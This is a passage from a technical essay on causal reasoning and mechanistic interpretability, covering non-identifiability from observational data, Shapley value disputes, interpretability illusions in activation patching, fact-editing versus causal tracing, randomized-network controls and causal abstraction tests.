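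*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives an even shorter proof. A procedure that depends only on the data distribution must return the same answer in any two worlds that share that distribution. If the true effects differ between those worlds, the answer is wrong in at least one of them.

A larger network doesn't help. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that for any structural causal model of the kind they study, some neural model matches it exactly, including its answers about interventions and counterfactuals. So there is a neural model with the right equations for World 1. But other neural models fit the same observations equally well and give different answers about interventions, and training on observations doesn't favor the right one. Xia and colleagues also show that the causal models for which a match on observations guarantees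 a match on interventions form a set of measure zero, so a causal model drawn at random would almost surely not be among them.

Even unlimited observations can leave out information about the effects of interventions, and the amount missing can grow quickly with the number of variables. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of causal models with $n$ variables in which this amount grows roughly as $n^2$. These models are a worst case, designed to make the amount of missing information large.

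The argument shows that when two causal accounts fit the training data equally well, we can't tell which is right by looking inside the network. Observations do rule out many other accounts, such as one in which each unit of sales adds two drownings and nothing else links the two. Whether networks ever contain correct causal structure is a separate question.

### Data and assumptions that separate the worlds

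The argument's second step fails if the training data include experiments. Suppose somebody sets ice-cream sales at random on half the days, with the same variance as before. On those days, sales and drownings are unrelated in World 1, while the slope is still 0.5 in World 2. The two worlds then produce different data, so networks trained on them will differ.

Even so, we can't read the causal effect directly off the network. If nothing in the data marks the lottery days, a network in World 1 averages the two kinds of day and learns a slope of 0.25, although the true effect is 0. To find the true effect, we need data that mark the lottery days, and we need to look at the network's predictions for those days. Xia and colleagues quote Pearl's judgement that deep-learning systems can't answer questions about interventions, but he limits it in the same way, to hold "as long as they use only rung-one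 data", meaning observations alone.

Language models usually don't meet that condition, because people write about experiments. Text from World 1 would probably include an article explaining that heat increases both ice-cream sales and drownings. A model trained on it could repeat the explanation, and patching might show where the model stores it. But the evidence for the explanation comes from whatever investigation the article reports, and we could read the article ourselves. If the article is wrong, the model may store the mistake in the same way.

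Data from several environments can also help distinguish the two worlds. Suppose heat varies more in a second town, with variance 2. In World 1, sales there have variance 3 and a covariance of 2 with drownings, so the slope rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. In World 2, the slope stays at 0.5 even if sales vary more, because sales still affect drownings in the same way. A change in slope therefore counts against World 2, provided the towns don't also differ in how dangerous ice cream is. This assumption about the world has to come from outside the network.

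Other assumptions can rule out worlds without any new data. If we know that sales always come before drownings, we can rule out a world in which rescues draw crowds who buy ice cream. Xia and colleagues use a causal diagram, which states which variables may affect which others and which may share hidden causes, and then check whether it leaves only one possible answer. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives an example of why such methods are useful. Nobody is allowed to put pregnant women under stress to see how it affects the fetus, so researchers may have only observations to work with. When the assumptions leave only one answer, a statistician can calculate it from the data without looking inside a network.

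Cheng and colleagues set out assumptions under which changing a model's input reveals a direct cause. The model must reproduce the probabilities in the data exactly, and the independences in the data must match those in the causal diagram. There must be no unobserved variables, and no input may be an effect of the outcome. Changing an input then changes the prediction on average if and only if that input is a direct cause of the outcome. In World 1, the network would need the temperature as well as the sales figure. The best prediction would then be $D = H$, and raising the sales input would no longer change it.

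In medicine, it matters whether a model's input is a cause or an effect of the outcome it predicts. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British group working on AI in healthcare, describes a hypothetical system that warns of sepsis and an explanation tool that identifies low blood pressure as the main reason for the warning. Low blood pressure is a good warning sign because sepsis causes it. A drug that raised the patient's blood pressure would lower the predicted risk without curing the infection.

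Hidden causes are harder to exclude. Cheng and colleagues extend their result to cases where a direct cause is hidden but the model receives a "proxy", a measured effect of that cause. They accept proxies as suitable substitutes when explaining a model. Ice-cream sales in World 1 are such a proxy for heat, so the network's reliance on them is legitimate by this standard, even though banning ice cream would not save anyone.

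### Three effects that are easy to confuse

The ice-cream network is so simple that changing its input and changing the matching internal value have the same effect. In a transformer that reads text, we have to keep three effects apart:

| Effect | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state on output | An activation | The model's output |
| Concept in the text on output | The text, in one respect only | The model's output |
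| Concept on its outcome in the world | The thing the text is about | What happens |

Activation patching measures the effect of changing an activation inside the network. The effect of changing a concept in the text is often harder to measure, because someone has to write a version that differs from the original only in that concept. Swapping a name is easy, but rewriting an article about one politician as if it were about another tends to change the topics and tone as well.

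In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate the second effect without rewriting texts. They worked with BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They wanted to find out how much adjectives affect a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative, so they trained another copy of BERT to lose the information about which words are adjectives while keeping the information about other parts of speech. They then compared the outputs of classifiers built on the two copies. As a check, they deleted the adjectives from the reviews and measured the change directly.

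Deleting the adjectives changed the class probabilities by an average of 0.397, summed over both classes. CausaLM's estimate was 0.385. Comparing the outputs for reviews that differed in their use of adjectives gave 0.01, so the correlational estimate missed almost the whole effect.

Feder and colleagues point out that the outcome here is the classifier's decision, whereas most causal studies are about outcomes in the world. Their other results show how much the two can differ. They trained classifiers to recognise the mood in sentences such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", then swapped the name for one more common among another racial group. In a dataset with almost no correlation between names and moods, the swap changed the output by 0.014. When they built a correlation into the training data, the change rose to 0.345. The researchers had changed only which sentences the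 classifier learned from, not how anyone felt.

The same study shows that the effect of changing a model's activations can be a poor guide to the effect of changing its input. For comparison, Feder and colleagues removed the directions in BERT's activations from which a linear classifier can predict the racial group. On the data without the correlation, this changed the output by 0.591, about 42 times the effect of swapping the name. They suspect that it also removed information about other concepts. CausaLM's own estimate was 0.046, about three times the effect of the swap. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) explicitly distinguishes interventions on the model from changes to the prompt, and studies the text that models generate after an intervention.

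Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, brought people in to measure something closer to the third effect. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them as if one aspect of the meal had been different, such as a friendly waiter instead of a rude one. This gave 15,089 texts, and five people rated each on a scale of one to five stars. Changing an aspect from negative to positive raised the ratings by these amounts:

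| Aspect | Human readers | BERT classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the classifier has captured the real-world effects. That is fair for food and noise, and the classifier ranks the four aspects in the right order. But its response to service is 45% larger than the readers'. This may be because restaurants with good service also tend to have good food, so a classifier trained to predict ratings attributes some of the effect of food to service. We can see the discrepancy only because people rewrote and rated the reviews. Even the human column describes how readers react to a review, not how a diner would have felt about a different waiter.

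The rewritten reviews also let Abraham and colleagues test methods meant to explain a classifier in terms of concepts. Most did worse than a very simple method, which finds another review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts the classifier's output for one review from its output for the other. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) responds by training a second model to copy the classifier's behaviour on both original and rewritten texts. This may well explain the classifier better, but it still doesn't show cause and effect in the world outside the classifier.

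### The dispute over Shapley values

Researchers had already argued about this distinction when discussing Shapley values, which come from game theory and are a popular way to divide the credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. We reveal the inputs one at a time, note how much each one changes the expected prediction, and average over all possible orders. This requires computing the expected prediction when only some inputs are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest.

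The conditional method fills in the unknown inputs with values that tend to occur with the known ones. The interventional method draws them from the data regardless of the known ones, as if an experimenter had set the known inputs by hand. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second input. In the data, each input is 0 or 1 equally often and the two always match. For the input (1, 1), the model predicts 1, which is 0.5 above the average prediction.

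With the interventional method, setting $x_2 = 1$ does not change the expected prediction, so the first input gets the full credit of 0.5. With the conditional method, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so learning $x_2$ first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1. Learning $x_2$ after $x_1$ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.25, although the model never uses $x_2$.

Janzing and colleagues treat the numbers fed into a model as separate variables from the features of the real object, and say that only the numbers cause the model's output. They therefore prefer the interventional method. But Frye, Rowat and Feige point out in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that this method can produce impossible inputs, such as a husband who has never married, because it fills in some inputs without regard to the others.

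In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the interventional and conditional methods of assigning credit to features suit different purposes. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit because the model doesn't use it, while the conditional method gave it some because it correlates with the other features. In a second test, on loan applications, changing the features that the interventional method ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. An applicant who wants a loan has good reason to care about the bank's estimate, but lowering it doesn't show that the applicant became any more likely to repay.

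The opposite case used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. When the model used few genes, the conditional method recovered more of the 40 than the interventional method did. Switching to a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also helped the interventional method recover more of them. So the apparent findings about genes depended partly on the choice of model, even though the data were the same.

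Chen and colleagues call the conditional method "true to the data", which is weaker than being true to the world. In their simulation, all 40 causes were among the measured genes, but when a cause is hidden, the conditional method fails like any other. In the ice-cream example, sales are the only input, so the two methods agree. Both attribute $0.5\,i$ predicted drownings to sales of $i$ in World 1 and in World 2.

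Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, add the missing information by hand. Their model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, $f = x_2$, but the data also include the season, $x_1$. Suppose both are scores with an average of zero, and the expected temperature is half the season score. On a day with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, the interventional method gives temperature the full credit of 1. If we specify that season affects temperature, the causal method gives each 0.5. If we specify instead that an unobserved common cause affects both, temperature gets all the credit again. The model and the data are the same each time, so the difference comes entirely from the causal diagram we supplied. The method also still explains predicted rentals, which may not respond to the weather as real rentals do.

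### Reading causes off a predictive model

Businesses run into this problem when they use a predictive model to decide what to do. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues at Microsoft simulated 10,000 customers so that they would know every true effect. They trained a model to predict which customers would renew a subscription and applied SHAP, a widely used program for calculating Shapley values.

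According to the SHAP plots, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, running into one makes renewal less likely, and a discount makes it slightly more likely. The model got both effects wrong because the data didn't include customers' need for the product, which plays the same role here as heat does in World 1. Customers who need the product report more bugs, receive smaller discounts and renew anyway.

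The model's estimate for advertising was wrong for a different reason. Advertising had no effect on renewal in the simulation, but the model gave it a positive one, even though the data included everything that influenced both. Advertising happened to track both how much customers used the product and how recently it had been upgraded, and a training method that favours simple models will use one variable that reflects two causes instead of the causes themselves. So a model can be misleading about causes even when its training data contain enough information to identify them.

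A method called double machine learning corrected that mistake. It predicts both advertising and renewal from the other features, then checks whether the unexplained parts of the two are correlated. The result showed no evidence that advertising had an effect. The method still gave a large negative effect for discounts, because it can only adjust for measured causes. Without this method, the model got one effect right, that of the regional economy, which varied independently of the customer's other features in the simulation. Features like that are rare in ordinary business records, and Dillon and colleagues note that the usual way to get one is to run an experiment, such as giving out discounts at random.

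## How can an intervention work and still misdescribe the network?

An intervention can change a network's output exactly as researchers predicted, but through a pathway the network never uses on ordinary prompts. So researchers can claim more than their evidence supports even when they describe only the network's computation and not its relation to the world. The clearest example is a network small enough to work through by hand.

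### A route that is normally closed

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$. The read-out weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is twice the second hidden number plus the third, and it always equals $x$. The third number carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input, but it doesn't affect the output because its read-out weight is 0. The second is 0 for every input, though changing it would change the output.

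Instead of replacing a whole activation, researchers can patch along one direction, which replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it. For the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, the sum of the first two numbers takes the donor's value, while their difference and the third number stay as they were. Suppose the input is 1 and the donor run had an input of 5. The hidden vector starts as (1, 0, 1). The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so the patched vector is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In general,

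$$\left(\tfrac{x+x'}{2},\ \tfrac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right) \;\longrightarrow\; 2\cdot\tfrac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$$

Patching the third number also gives 5. Someone who looked only at outputs would conclude that the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ carries the input through the network, although neither the first nor the second number contributes to the output in an ordinary run. In the patch along this direction, the first number supplied the information about the donor and the second affected the output. Patching either number alone leaves the output at 1. Replacing both completely changes the three numbers to (5, 0, 1) and also leaves the output at 1.

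An MLP layer in GPT-2 small multiplies 3,072 hidden activations by a matrix to produce 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. When one attention head writes a signal to the residual stream and a later head reads it, an MLP layer between them also receives the signal. Some of its hidden activations then vary with the signal, including along directions that the matrix discards. Another direction would write the same signal to the residual stream, but normally nothing activates it. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most MLP layers between communicating components to contain a misleading mixture of a direction of each kind, though their argument is informal and not a proof.

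They found one for the indirect-object task in layer 8's MLP. This MLP lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which send the position signal, and the Name Movers, which read it, but plays no notable part in the circuit. They found the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause, and a successful patch made the model prefer the wrong name.

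| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer, all hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP layer, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

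The "disconnected part" is whatever the next weight matrices discard. It can't affect the output by itself, yet removing it from the MLP direction eliminates most of the intervention's effect. Replacing the entire MLP activation does nothing useful, just as replacing both of the first two numbers did nothing in the small network. In the residual stream, replacing the whole vector works, and removing the disconnected part reduces the effect only slightly.

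### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group behind DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because the direction that plainly carries the signal also fails it. In the small network, that direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. The read-out discards the part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, leaving $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patched with this remainder, the output moved from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, losing 80% of the expected change.

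That loss comes from using the remainder at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length one, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the patched vector is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. They write that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is wrong for this example. But rescaling doesn't fix the test here, because the suspect direction $(1, 1, 0)$ has the same remainder apart from its length, so it passes too. A read-out with a single output responds to only one direction, and the test needs a read-out that responds to more than one.

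Their better objection is about the description. If the hidden numbers are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, the output is

$$2h_2 + h_3 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3$$

which on ordinary inputs is $x - x + x$. Described like this, the network has no closed route. It has a copy of the input that another copy cancels, and the patch changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that their labels for the small network are artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles. They add that in a real transformer the same manoeuvre would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of the residual stream. They also find it implausible that every MLP layer on such a path contains two signals that happen to cancel.

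The two groups also interpret the 4.2% differently. Wu and colleagues treat it as a failure to find anything, since their own studies routinely reach much higher figures, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the model Alpaca. They point out that a large fall in logit difference can barely affect the model's output. If a patch moves the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still picks the same name. Makelov and colleagues had argued that 46.7% is a lot for one direction in one component, because three such components would change the answer.

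The two sides hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped 70% of answers by intervening in the residual stream and 4% by intervening in the MLP layer. They also accept that such directions will be common. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the paper it criticises.

Researchers still disagree about whether an account of how the network works should include a route that ordinary prompts never activate. That seems to depend on the claim being made. If the claim is about what the MLP layer contributes to the model's answer on ordinary prompts, replacing the layer's whole activation is the more relevant experiment, and it shows that the layer contributes almost nothing to the position signal. The direction is still a real discovery about what could change the model's answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic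 Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) take the similar view that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even when the account of its role in the mechanism is wrong.

### Activations that no prompt produces

In an ordinary run of the small network, the second number is always zero, so the patched vector (3, 2, 1) can't occur. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) investigated how often interventions take activations outside their natural range, and when this matters.

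They measured the divergence with the L2 distance, which is the straight-line distance between an activation and its altered version. They also used the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least distance, on average, that the points in one collection of activations would have to move to match another collection. As a baseline, they compared natural activations with other natural activations. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, DAS, and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned features. All three produced more divergence than the baseline.

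Some divergence from natural activations is almost unavoidable, even when every patched value comes from a real run. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this kind always produces some points outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinates.

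Leaving the region is harmless to many claims if the rest of the network doesn't respond. The next matrix may discard the change, or later layers may use only the sign of a number, so that replacing 2 with 5 has no effect. Even then, the change could matter to a claim about the steps before its effect disappears.

A harmful case takes a slightly larger network. Its input is four numbers, $(a, b, c, d)$, and it has three hidden units, each set to zero if its formula gives a negative result:

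$$u_1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5, \qquad u_2 = b - 0.5, \qquad u_3 = a + b - c - d$$

The score is the sum of the three, and a positive score means class A. The average class-A input minus the average class-B input is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding this difference to the class-B inputs should turn them into class A.

| Input | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
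| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) altered to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) altered to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but with (0, 0, 1, 0) it succeeds entirely through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The effect disappeared when they moved the altered vectors to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A inputs. This check is fairly rough, because that average, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), isn't a natural input either.

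An intervention can also cause a change that appears only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third class, C, whose score is $u_3 + v - 1$, where $v$ comes from the context. Class A now scores $u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3$, class B always scores 0.25, and ties go to A. For the altered input with $u_3 = 0.5$, both A and B score 0.25. If $v$ is 0.5, C scores 0 and the network answers A, as intended. If $v$ is 0.9, C scores 0.4 and wins, whereas on natural inputs it would score −0.1. An experimenter who tested only contexts with low values of $v$ would miss this error. Testing every context is impossible in practice, so they recommend reporting the divergence and trying a range of contexts.

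They also tested a partial remedy, which adds a penalty while DAS searches for a direction. The penalty keeps each patched activation close to the average of natural activations that should carry the same information. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the success rate. On synthetic data, training with only a version of the penalty cut the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred better to classes left out of training. Across those runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well directions transferred. These results are encouraging, but the transfer results come from very simple networks. The penalty also does not distinguish harmless from harmful divergence, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

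### From tracing facts to editing them

Researchers had found a mismatch between successful edits and supposed mechanisms before anyone described dormant pathways. In 2022, Meng and colleagues, who made the Eiffel Tower edit, decided where to edit using a method they called causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, then restored clean activations one place at a time. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, and restoring the right MLP outputs brings much of it back.

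On average, the largest effects came from early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues took this as a guide to where the model stores facts, and designed an editing method, ROME, for those layers. ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP layer by adding a rank-one matrix built from two vectors, one that responds to the subject and one that pushes the output towards the new answer. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm the tracing.

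In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew, tracing each fact and editing it at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that editing methods usually change, but edits at the usual layers still worked.

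Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But they got similar results with other editing methods, with other measures of success and in GPT-2 XL. They also tried editing tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance.

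They conclude that tracing shows which activations carry the information during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it. This doesn't refute the tracing results, but a successful edit no longer confirms them. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

Dormant pathways may explain why edits work in the "wrong" layers. For each of 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) used DAS to find a direction along which a patch would swap the answer. The patches often worked, but replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, and so did patching without the disconnected part of the direction. They also proved that for any patch along one direction, some rank-one edit gives the same MLP output at that token. A ROME-style edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store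 the fact, by activating a dormant pathway there.

Wu and colleagues object that fitting a direction to a single pair of facts is bound to succeed, because the direction only has to produce one known answer. They would train on many facts and test on others. Their criticism is fair if the experiment is meant to find a mechanism, but it matters less if the experiment is meant to explain ROME, which also fits each edit to one fact. According to the published version, the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

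In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca. They used probes to select the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true from false answers. Pushing those heads' activations in the "truthful" direction improved the answers far more than doing the same with 16 random sets of 16 heads, a comparison most readers would accept as a good control.

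But the edit and the choice of heads came from the same activation statistics, so heads where the probe did badly may have received bad edits. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The trained edits worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning across all the model's heads, and they often worked just as well at random heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. An edit at any one of five of these heads was as effective as the full fine-tuning, though none of the five had scored well with the probe.

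If an edit would have succeeded at almost any location, its success at the expected one is little evidence for that location. The selected heads might still be special in some other way, since they kept a small advantage when Wang and Veitch measured the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the answers the model wrote.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Makelov and colleagues then replaced the weights of the MLP layer in the indirect-object experiment with random numbers. They could still find a direction that changed the model's answer, and its effect was stronger than before. The direction couldn't be part of anything the layer had learned about names, because the layer's weights were random.

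*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects such cases. The title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. In interpretability, researchers have obtained plausible results from randomly initialised networks using probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and methods that highlight important inputs.

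The proposed control is to run the entire analysis again on randomised copies of the network. If $B$ copies yield $k$ scores at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If none of 100 copies scores as high as the real one, $p$ is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get $p$ just below 0.05.

In one test, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT. The probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers. So comparing probes with guessing attributes to the network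 information that was already in its input.

Sometimes the control weakens a finding without eliminating it. Probes can estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They explain about 45% of the variance from the word vectors alone, and about 38% after random layers. Probes do better after trained layers than after random ones, and the difference is clear by the last layer. Training seems to add some geographic information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

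These three tests used probes, and the evidence on causal methods comes from other studies. The paper calls comparison with random networks a low bar. This comparison identifies methods that find structure in anything, but it won't reveal that a researcher has described only one of a trained network's two backup routes, since several incompatible mechanisms may fit the same experimental results.

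Different random controls also test different things. Randomising one block of layers tests whether those layers matter to the finding. Randomising the layers while keeping the word vectors fixed tests what the layers add to those vectors. Shuffling the labels tests whether the analysis finds patterns in noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests using partly trained versions of the network or randomly rotating its activations.

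### Checks for each failure

Most of these problems have a fairly cheap check:

| Possible failure | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The patch opens a route that is normally closed | Patch the whole component, then patch the direction without its disconnected part | Either experiment has much less effect than the original patch |
| The patch creates unnatural activations | Measure the divergence, and look for units that are active only after the patch | Divergence well above that between natural runs, or newly active units |
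| The patch has effects in other contexts | Repeat it on prompts of other kinds | New, unrelated changes in the output |
| The search has fitted its examples | Test the direction on new names, facts and sentence templates | The effect disappears |
| The edit would work anywhere | Train the best edit for randomly chosen locations too | Random locations do as well |
| The method finds structure in anything | Run the whole analysis on randomised networks | Similar scores |

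Lamsiyah and colleagues add checks on the edit itself, such as making an edit of the same size that should have no particular meaning and using only replacement values that occur naturally. Sparse autoencoders need a further precaution because they reconstruct activations imperfectly. Suppose an activation of 10 is reconstructed as 9, and the experimenter wants to reduce one feature's contribution by 2. Putting the edited reconstruction into the network changes the activation to 7, which combines the edit with the reconstruction error. Subtracting 2 from the original activation gives 8, which isolates the edit. Running the network on the unedited reconstruction shows the effect of the error alone.

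The evidence is better for the position signal in GPT-2 small's residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found one direction for it by searching for an effect on the output, and another by calculating which change would most shift the Name Movers' attention. Patching along the calculated direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5%, although they had not trained it to affect the answer. The S-Inhibition heads write to the direction found by the search, as the circuit predicts. The patch also replaces the signal at a point that all the earlier layers' contributions to that token must pass through, so the signal from earlier components can't bypass the patch at that token.

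## When does the evidence single out one mechanism?

Evidence singles out one mechanism only if researchers have tried an intervention for which the candidate mechanisms would produce different results. An experiment can pass every check for dormant routes and unnatural activations and still fit several incompatible accounts of how a network works. For one network with six hidden units, researchers listed the candidates and found more than 45,000 that fitted perfectly.

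### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction gives a testable meaning to the claim that a network implements an algorithm. Researchers write down a simple algorithm as a structural causal model, match each of its variables to a part of the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network respond alike to the same change. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an adder that takes three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, like the one described earlier.

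Suppose we guess that the network first computes $S = x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. To test this with an interchange intervention, we run the network on one input, the base, but replace the value at $L$ with its value from a run on another input, the source. We make the same replacement for $S$ in the algorithm. If the base is $(x, y, z) = (1, 2, 3)$ and the source is $(4, 5, 6)$, $S$ changes from 3 to 9, so the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The guess passes this test if the network also outputs 12.

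This is a much weaker test than it looks. If $L$ really holds $y + z$, the copied value is 11, the network adds the 1 from the base, and the output is again 12. If $L$ holds $x + z$, the output is 10 + 2, which is also 12. All three accounts agree because each source digit is exactly 3 larger than the base digit. Writing $x'$, $y'$ and $z'$ for the source digits, the first two accounts predict

$$x' + y' + z \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + y' + z'$$

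These differ unless $x' - x = z' - z$. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, they predict 12 and 15.

Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs. An adder of three digits has 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs, which a computer can check. Nobody can do this for a language model, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

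$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{interventions after which the outputs match}}{\text{interventions tested}}$$

IIA depends heavily on the sample. If $L$ holds $y + z$, the false guess that it holds $x + y$ has an IIA of 6.7% on random digits, 37.5% if every digit is 0 or 1, and 100% on pairs like the first one above. The later theory of Geiger and colleagues therefore defines IIA relative to a probability distribution over interventions.

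That theory comes with a slightly richer example. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to combine a base input with a separate source input for each variable. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and confirmed in code that the two agree in every case. These tests include setting both variables at once, which patching one site at a time does not do.

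Trained networks can fail such tests, so training alone doesn't guarantee a good score. In the 2021 study, the harder task was judging whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words like "every", "no" and "not". A classifier built on BERT was 88% accurate and partly matched an algorithm taken from logic, while an older type of network was 46% accurate and did not match it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

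Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as

$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a)$$

The first formula reads "at least one, but not both", and the second reads "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". They always give the same answer but need different intermediate results, so we can reasonably ask which one a network uses.

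Some researchers look for a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues imitated this approach by running each possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways to interpret its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

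Other researchers propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried this with only two candidate algorithms. They found that both fitted, with a total of 159 ways to match them to the network's units at an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

It is more troubling that two different algorithms both have perfect scores than that there are 85 circuits, since two subnetworks count as different circuits even if they differ only by one connection that has no effect.

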